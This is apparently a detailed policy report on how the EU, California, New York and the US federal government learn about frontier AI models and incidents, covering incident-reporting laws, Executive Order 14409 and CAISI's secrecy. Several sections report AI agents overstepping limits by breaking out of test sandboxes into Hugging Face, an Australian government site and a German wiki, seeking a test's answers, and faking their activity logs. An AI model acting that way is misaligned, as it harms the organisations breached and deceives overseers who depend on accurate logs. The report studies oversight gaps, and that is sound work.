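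- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

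These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies. It can also question company staff, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The AI Office was adding 38 staff to monitor companies, Fortune (2026) reported.

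SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and applies most duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a transparency report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the company chooses another reasonable schedule.

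Companies also have 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. The law defines such a risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
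- A company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions as California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which large developers will fund. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley, explains that the office can write rules requiring more information after an incident. California's emergency office has no such power.

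| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Notice of training | Within two weeks of knowing the model will pass 10^25 FLOP | None | None |
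| Internal use | No regular report | Summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months | The same, but the office must agree to any other schedule |
| At release | Confidential Model Report | Public transparency report | Public transparency report |
| Incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
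| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million, 300 times California's. Both American laws also require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but the fines for not reporting apply only to large developers.

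In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. But no federal statute overrides those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). SB 53 therefore remained in force in early December 2026, and the RAISE Act was due to start on schedule. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The Illinois legislature has passed a similar measure that also requires an independent audit, according to AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*.

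### An imagined model under the three laws

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU Code and works in both California and New York. On 1 February 2027 it starts a 90-day training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. At a steady pace, the run passes the EU threshold on the third day and the American threshold on the thirtieth. Staff use the finished model for three months before customers can, and the company sends the states its summaries at the end of each quarter. In June the company discovers that one of its agents has broken into another firm's server and copied confidential files, without hurting anyone.

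| Date | European Commission | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027: training starts | Notice that the model will pass the threshold, by 15 February at the latest | Nothing about this model | Nothing about this model |
| 2 May: training ends and internal use starts | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| 10 June: company discovers the break-in | Incident report by 15 June, if the duty applies before release | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
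| 30 June: end of quarter | Nothing new | Summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | The same |
| 1 August: release | Model Report | Public transparency report | Public transparency report |
| 1 February 2028: six months after release | Updated Model Report | Two more quarterly summaries | Two more quarterly summaries and the state's first annual incident report |

Only the Commission would know about the model while it was still in training. Biden's executive order would have given the US government similar notice, but neither state law revived that requirement. California and New York might first hear of the model on 30 June, two months after staff started using it, and the summary could be very short. Until August, all three might lack a full account of what the model could do.

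### How governments learned about escaped agents

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its agents were responsible. They had been looking for the answers to a test of hacking ability they were taking. OpenAI told Bloomberg, without giving dates, that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The Financial Express reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission by 31 July. Anthropic had just disclosed three break-ins by its own models.

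A California official told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had reached much the same conclusion in July, though less firmly. Three of the four kinds of critical incident require actual harm on a scale that had not occurred. The fourth requires deception, and nobody outside OpenAI knew then whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. It also requires a material increase in catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena thought would be hardest to show.

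SB 53 excludes tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exclusion does not cover its test, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes tests of this kind. In late August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to establish. The state still does not appear to have changed its position. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

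The outside investigation was useful but narrow. OpenAI limited it to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, though the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company handled the incident. A regulator would probably have started with those questions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced his own investigation.

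The Australian government waited longer to hear about a break-in to one of its own systems. On 18 June, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research public spending on medicines got round restrictions on a Medicare statistics website and opened files that were not public. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent the email to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. Services Australia told the country's signals intelligence agency five days later, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 23 September. It was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Reuters' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*.

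The government waited 84 days for notice. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to tell Services Australia. A deadline like New York's would have cut the 30 days to three, and one like California's would have cut them to 15, but neither would have helped OpenAI discover the breach sooner, which would have required better monitoring. It is not clear whether Australian law required OpenAI to report the breach. The company apologised on 29 September and said it should have notified the government sooner, according to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*.

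In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a German website in May. News reports described the site as a programming wiki that anyone could edit and said the agents used it to coordinate their work. Anantam IAS's *EU AI Act* (2026), a page for Indian civil service candidates, says the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the case. This may be the first publicly known incident report under the Act.

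| Incident in 2026 | When and how a government learned | Did a law require notice? |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki, May | Commission had an incident report by 7 September | Not in California; unclear in the EU |
| Australian Medicare statistics website, 18 June | Email from OpenAI on 10 September | Unclear in Australia |
| Hugging Face, July | Public statements on 16 and 21 July; OpenAI briefed the Commission by 31 July | Not according to California; disputed in the EU |
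| Three organisations entered during Anthropic's tests | Public statement on 30 July; Anthropic briefed the Commission by 31 July | Not in California; disputed in the EU |

AISI was running the test from which the July escape occurred, so the British government learned about the escape on the day AISI's security staff noticed it. No law would have guaranteed the government such early notice of an escape at a company.

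### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, called a meeting of the EU's scientific panel on 9 October to discuss the escapes. On the panel's advice, the AI Office asked Anthropic and OpenAI about security, outside evaluation and how they monitored use of their models, Punto Informatico reports. The Commission also asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The replies came 18 weeks after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face hack.

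Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned formal investigations of both companies that month or possibly in January. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent questions and was assessing the answers.

The companies could argue that the Act does not apply. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and some lawyers think this covers agents that escape from an internal test. But a Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission would not apply the rules while a model stayed in testing, but would if the model escaped and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

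The wording of the Act supports each side in part. Article 55 requires companies to reduce systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling it, which would achieve little if everything before release were exempt. Article 2 also says that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to refer to planned trials, and OpenAI had not planned for its agents to reach the internet. The exemption should be harder to claim for a test of a model already on the market, and OpenAI's agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model by late July, as well as an unreleased model.

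If the lawyers who favour a broad exemption are correct, the Commission may not be entitled to an incident report when an unreleased model causes harm. Under the official's interpretation, it would be entitled to one once an agent had affected the EU market, but not if the company stopped the agent just before it reached the internet. In either case, officials would not hear about near misses, which could warn them before anyone outside the company is harmed.

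### Protection for employees who report risks

Employees can tell a government about things their company does not have to report. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them or use a contract to keep them quiet. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

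Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates, and normally share the reports with directors every quarter. These protections do not cover an engineer who finds a problem but has no safety duties, although an older California law protects employees who report illegal conduct. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The European Commission has opened confidential reporting channels for employees and users, and the EU's general rules against retaliation have covered reports under the AI Act since August 2026.

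No public finding or penalty appears to have come from a protected report so far. Employees may still have filed reports, since these are confidential and California's attorney general will publish the first anonymised summary in 2027 at the earliest. In public, more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development, and an Anthropic researcher resigned over safety. Such protests show officials that insiders are worried, but they do not provide the test results and internal messages that an investigator would need.

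The best-known allegation of an SB 53 breach came from a watchdog group, which in February 2026 accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### Cost, leaks and empty paperwork

Industry groups opposed the state laws partly because of the burden of complying. Before SB 53 passed, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association told Stateline that the bill's "vague disclosure and reporting mandates" would add to companies' work. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association warned in December 2026 that different rules in each state were especially hard on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

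That concern matters little for these laws, since most of the duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. An incident report to California needs only a date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that measures such as reporting rules and whistleblower protection would place a negligible burden on companies while preparing governments to act later if needed. A company operating in all three places would, however, have to meet several deadlines for the same incident. Both state laws partly address this by letting their authorities accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule.

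Leaks are a more serious concern. A detailed incident report could show an attacker how to repeat a break-in or reveal an unreleased model to a rival. Both states exempt the reports from public records laws and restrict access to summaries of internal use. But these protections can keep the information from people who could use it. SB 53, for example, lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government but does not mention sharing the internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena argue that information about national security is of little use "if locked away in a state agency". New York's law lets its office share both kinds of document with other government bodies.

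Reports can also be useless or misleading. Because the states ask for summaries of "any" assessment of internal use, a company that does a weaker assessment has less to disclose. Both states require each company to follow its published framework, which must cover internal use, but the company writes that framework itself. Arnold and Llerena want minimum standards for assessments. They also suggest that companies send a short notice while still dealing with an incident and give the details afterwards.

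California's annual report on incidents, due from January 2027, could be misleading. It will count only critical incidents, so it could record none for 2026 even though agents from several companies broke into other organisations' systems. Legislators who relied on that number would miss incidents that had been reported in the news. This is a strong argument for changing what companies have to report, but not for abolishing the duty. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

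### Proposals for wider reporting

In August, with only days left in the state legislature's session, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It proposed covering conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal would have covered the Hugging Face hack and probably the Australian one, but perhaps not agents using a wiki that anyone can edit.

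On 18 November, Governor Newsom recommended strengthening California's AI laws, including by widening incident reporting. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also proposes compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that Newsom had already signed two laws that set standards for AI auditors and create a register of them.

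In Congress, the leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Its current text would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a plan to let states keep any rules that protect the public more than federal ones do. An earlier draft by the same two members would have required audits of large developers every six months, protected whistleblowers and allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Democrats will control both houses from January, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) says states may still act faster than Congress.

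A separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). In a May letter to President Trump, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed incident reporting that would include near misses and apply whether or not a company had released the model. If a federal law had required such reporting before the summer, it could have covered OpenAI's first signs of trouble in May, two months before the Hugging Face hack.

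Britain has no general rule requiring AI companies to report an escaped agent. Data protection law can require a leak of personal data to be reported, but the duty falls mainly on the organisation that held the data, which may not know an AI agent took them. In September the House of Commons science committee asked the government what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The bill that MPs called for in November could make incident reports compulsory.

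## The United States moves model testing into secret, April–September 2026

No federal law requires American developers to report on their models, so the federal government's knowledge of unreleased models depends on agreements that the companies can leave. In May 2026 those agreements expanded to cover five companies. A month later President Trump gave security agencies the lead in reviewing the most capable models, and officials told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. A few officials probably learned more about frontier models than before, but Congress and the public heard less.

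### Mythos and a director who lasted four days

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it gave the model only to a limited group of companies and organisations, which used it to look for security flaws. A 2024 agreement gave CAISI a way to find out what the model could do, because its parent agency, NIST, was to get access to Anthropic's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the agreement did not provide for any public account of the results.

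Anthropic was on bad terms with the administration. The Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk in March, after the company refused to loosen its limits on military use. In April Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became director of CAISI. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, Tom's Hardware reported. The White House removed him after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House did so after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

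Chris Fall, who replaced him, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, so he knew how federal science agencies work. But CAISI had lost a director who had recently worked at Anthropic in the same month that Anthropic announced the model that most worried officials.

The White House may also have gained a direct role in managing CAISI around this time. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that, six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity.

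### Agreements with five companies

On 5 May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the administration's priorities. CAISI had already completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. Meta was not among the five companies, although Tom's Hardware wrote that every major American developer now took part.

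CAISI's staff could therefore compare unreleased models from five rival companies, which none of the companies could do. No other American civilian agency is known to have had such broad access to frontier models. The access still depended on the companies' goodwill, and the day before the announcement there were reports that the White House was considering a compulsory review because of Mythos.

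Later in May the Commerce Department deleted the section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why. The agreements apparently continued. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump called off the first signing of his AI security order because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model, and the version he signed on 2 June gives it up to 30. The text is in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The review has four steps:

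1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret tests of how well models can hack. They also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on reaches that level. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
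3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

A company can decline at any step. The order also bars using this section to require a licence or clearance for new models.

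Some news reports said the 30 days come before public release, but under the order they come before release to trusted partners. If partners then had the model for two weeks before everyone else, the government would first see it about six weeks before the public. But the order says "up to" 30 days, so the period could also be only three days. A month is long enough for automated hacking tests. METR needs one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, and AISI's longest published hacking runs have a median of under two days. A month would be too short for most studies with volunteers, but the order does not call for any because its tests cover only cybersecurity, not biological weapons or models that escape human control.

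President Biden's 2023 order required developers to provide information, but only as written answers. Trump's order gives officials access to the model itself if the company agrees. Developers could calculate in advance whether they would cross Biden's compute threshold, but the new threshold is classified, so they have to ask.

CAISI does not appear in the order. The three lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, but the order gives NIST no part in deciding which models are covered. It also does not require a report to Congress.

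Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directed the security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models broadly available to agency staff. It also directed them to help companies protect data centres and AI technology, which could include joint testing. The agencies would therefore learn about frontier models by using them as well as by reviewing them.

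### CAISI stops publishing

On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

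The halt need not have affected the NSA or the Treasury, since CAISI could send them its results directly. It mattered more to people without that access, such as members of Congress, state officials and companies choosing a model. As recently as 1 May, CAISI had published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that American businesses were free to use.

The halt either had exceptions or ended for some kinds of model. On 23 July CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The assessment did not name the American models, so readers could not tell which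 American company had the most capable hacking model.

### The export-control order of 12 June

In the week of the *Journal*'s report, Anthropic released a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department restricted two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Four members of the House, two from each party, described their understanding of the decision in a letter (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). The department had apparently sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice that a specific company needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement covered any transfer of the models to foreign persons, anywhere in the world.

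A company that offers a model over the internet cannot easily block only foreigners from using it. Both models went offline for 19 days. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models, but the disclaimer applied only to one section of the order and did not stop the department from using an older law.

CAISI had relevant findings, apparently from testing the model only days before it went offline, and Fall had reportedly had a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. But Transformer described the decision as the outcome of a struggle between people with access to the president, including David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. *Politico* named seven officials who took part in the first discussions of how to respond, none of whom worked at CAISI. They included Cairncross, Bessent,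 Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department.

Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, apparently after the models had gone offline. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

This account relies on press reports and unnamed sources, and officials may have had classified findings from the NSA that no journalist heard about. The decision-makers may also have received Fall's briefing and given other considerations more weight. But if CAISI's results had been central to the decision, its director would probably have been in the discussions from the start.

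Congress knew much less than the department. The four members who wrote on 18 June, including FRONTIER Act co-author Jay Obernolte, asked which technical evaluations the decision was based on and who had carried them out. They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether the department had tested all of them against the same standard. CAISI had access to five companies' models, so it was well placed to help answer that. The members also wanted to know whether Anthropic had been asked to fix the problem before it was ordered to restrict the models.

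The members offered to meet in a classified session, so the secrecy of the evidence was not a good reason to withhold answers. They asked for a reply by 26 June, while the models were still offline. No reply appears to be public.

### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

The government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 less severely. Officials first delayed the release and then approved it, again with little involvement from CAISI. For two weeks only approved organisations could use the model. De Mooy observed that outsiders could not tell when the review period started, on what grounds the government could extend it, or what would happen when it ended. By early August about 100 organisations had early access to frontier models, and the government had not published how it chose them.

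Officials seem to have run these approvals for at least five weeks before the framework governing them was final. The framework is dated 31 July, but messages to AI companies about partners cleared for early access to a "covered model" began by 25 June. The government listed these messages in October in reply to a freedom of information request.

The two cases also make it harder to call the review voluntary. A company that had watched Anthropic lose two products for 19 days had a strong reason to cooperate. De Mooy thought developers had probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. This pressure may have given the government better access than the order's wording suggests. Companies may also have learned that showing officials a very capable model can lead to restrictions on it.

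### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. Three days later it invited companies to a briefing. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand. The article predicted that the framework would resemble the reviews already under way. The White House then decided not to publish the framework.

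Public information about the framework's scope comes mostly from press reports. The framework reportedly covers only the most capable models from American developers and leaves out cheaper ones. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open-source models were largely absent from the preview. The government can test an open-weight model after release, so it loses less by leaving out these developers than it would by leaving out OpenAI or Anthropic. But it loses the warning before release, which is the only chance to act on an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

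Companies do not have to reveal their results or even whether they took part. In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its new Astra model and called the process "productive", but the public did not learn what the review had found.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four government bodies on 1 September. It wanted the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A White House spokesperson defended the secrecy: "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them" (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). Later in September, the two sides agreed on a narrower request.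 The administration still declined to produce the main documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

The government replied on 30 October, 12 weeks after the request, that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would not release any part of them. It did send Protect Democracy an index of the records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes.

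| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Stated reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; confidential internal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | Confidential internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

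The index revealed details that the White House had not. The framework is only seven pages long, so it probably contains few technical details, though other documents may contain more. The trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to the National Cyber Director's office, so existing customers seem to have the best chance of early access. A hospital or university that is not a customer may have none. The government pointed to the draft executive order for the legal authority. The draft includes a discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's legal advisers. When Bot Mutiny described the withheld records in early November, there was no sign of a court ruling on them.

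### The case for secrecy and for the security agencies

Some of what the government is hiding should stay secret. A hacking test loses much of its value if its tasks get into models' training data, because a model can then score well without being able to hack. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests for governments and companies, made this point in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Detailed results could also show attackers which model to use and for what.

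Semafor's opinion article *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the review is mainly meant to give the government a head start. If officials learn that a new model can break into a type of network, they can repair their own networks before others have the model. They might also use the knowledge against an adversary. Either advantage shrinks once the results are public. The article also argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so secrecy does not deprive the public of a reliable safety verdict.

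The NSA is a reasonable choice to lead these tests. It breaks into foreign computer systems and protects American ones. It can also compare a model's ability with real defences, which a small civilian office cannot easily do. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who wanted CAISI to keep publishing, called the NSA's expertise world-class in his letter to the White House. Companies may also share more with an agency that is used to keeping secrets.

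These arguments are strong for test tasks and recent results about dangerous abilities, but much weaker for the definition of a covered model, the length of a review or the criteria for choosing partners. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Homeland Security News Wire), a critic accepted that the government had to protect details an attacker could use, but saw no reason to hide definitions and criteria. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a company passed because its model was safe or because it had connections in the White House.

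De Mooy cited export rules as a precedent. For decades, the government has published limits in these rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. The comparison is imperfect because a model's hacking ability is harder to measure than a key's length, and a developer who knew the exact threshold could tune a model to stay just below it. But the government could describe the abilities that trigger a review without giving the score. AISI already publishes findings on American models while keeping its most dangerous tasks secret.

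### What Congress and outside experts asked for

Budd sent his letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, and the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published it. He supported the NSA's new role but asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible. He argued that other researchers build on published evaluations, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

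Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), he asked why CAISI had lost two directors, why the web page had gone and why officials had blocked the reports. He also pointed out that under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, CAISI was supposed to study whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's talking points and, as appropriate, publish its findings, but had reportedly left this subject out of its latest evaluations. Khanna asked for answers by 1 September. Neither he nor Budd appears to have received a public reply.

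Apart from the missing definition and the companies' right to refuse, the Congressional Research Service identified several gaps in the order:

- The criteria for a covered model might be too narrow, or the review too short to find the risks.
- The order came with no new money. The Treasury had not specifically requested funds for 2027 for the clearinghouse it had to set up, where companies and agencies would share information about software flaws.
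- It was unclear which organisations would do the technical work, such as developing the tests.
- Collecting details of models and security flaws in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

The last point is a risk for any government that tests unreleased models, and the risk is greater when the tests involve finding ways to break into networks.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA director's power both to set the standard and to decide whether a model meets it. No outside expert can spot flaws in the tests. The paper proposes using government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. They have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI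 developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

These assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government, because the Defense Department pays for much of their work. Their review would also take up some of the 30 days. But one official's secret decision can affect when a product reaches the market, so a second technical opinion would be valuable, and the centres could give it without making anything public.

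De Mooy's proposals would help the companies and Congress more. She wanted a fixed time limit on each review, after which a company could release its model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. Developers would get written reasons and a right of appeal. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Congress could use those figures to see whether the NSA was reviewing most frontier models or only a few, and publishing them would reveal nothing about how to attack a network.

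### CAISI since July

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said his appointment had always been temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head while he looked for a permanent one. In the autumn the administration renamed the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI. It still had no permanent director in November, according to an Associated Press story that América TeVé published as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

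CAISSI has resumed publishing some research on how to test models. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre, many of which have both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best answered around 67% of the questions correctly. Models often answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people with a task. The centre does not appear to have resumed its public assessments of named American frontier models.

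In October the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Mythos decision had shown that CAISI had results but little influence, and the transfer could fix that. Supporters told the Associated Press that it might also bring more money. Critics feared that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. If the centre publishes no assessments of American models, outsiders will struggle to tell whether that has happened.

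Cairncross left in mid-November. According to *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar* (Matishak, 2026), Trump intends to nominate Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is to fill in until the Senate confirms her. Clayton will therefore run the intelligence community while temporarily heading the office that holds the list of trusted partners and was due to supervise some of CAISSI's senior staff.

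## Learning about AI made in another country, 2025–2026

The Office of the National Cyber Director also affects what other countries can learn about new American models. In September 2026 news broke that it had asked two companies to withhold models from AISI. Britain has the world's best-funded government testing institute but no major AI developer, so its testers need the cooperation of foreign companies and the government that regulates them. Open-weight models are easier to study because any government can run them. For everything else, officials have to rely on satellite images, trade data, leaks and their intelligence agencies' findings.

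### AISI and Claude Mythos 5.1

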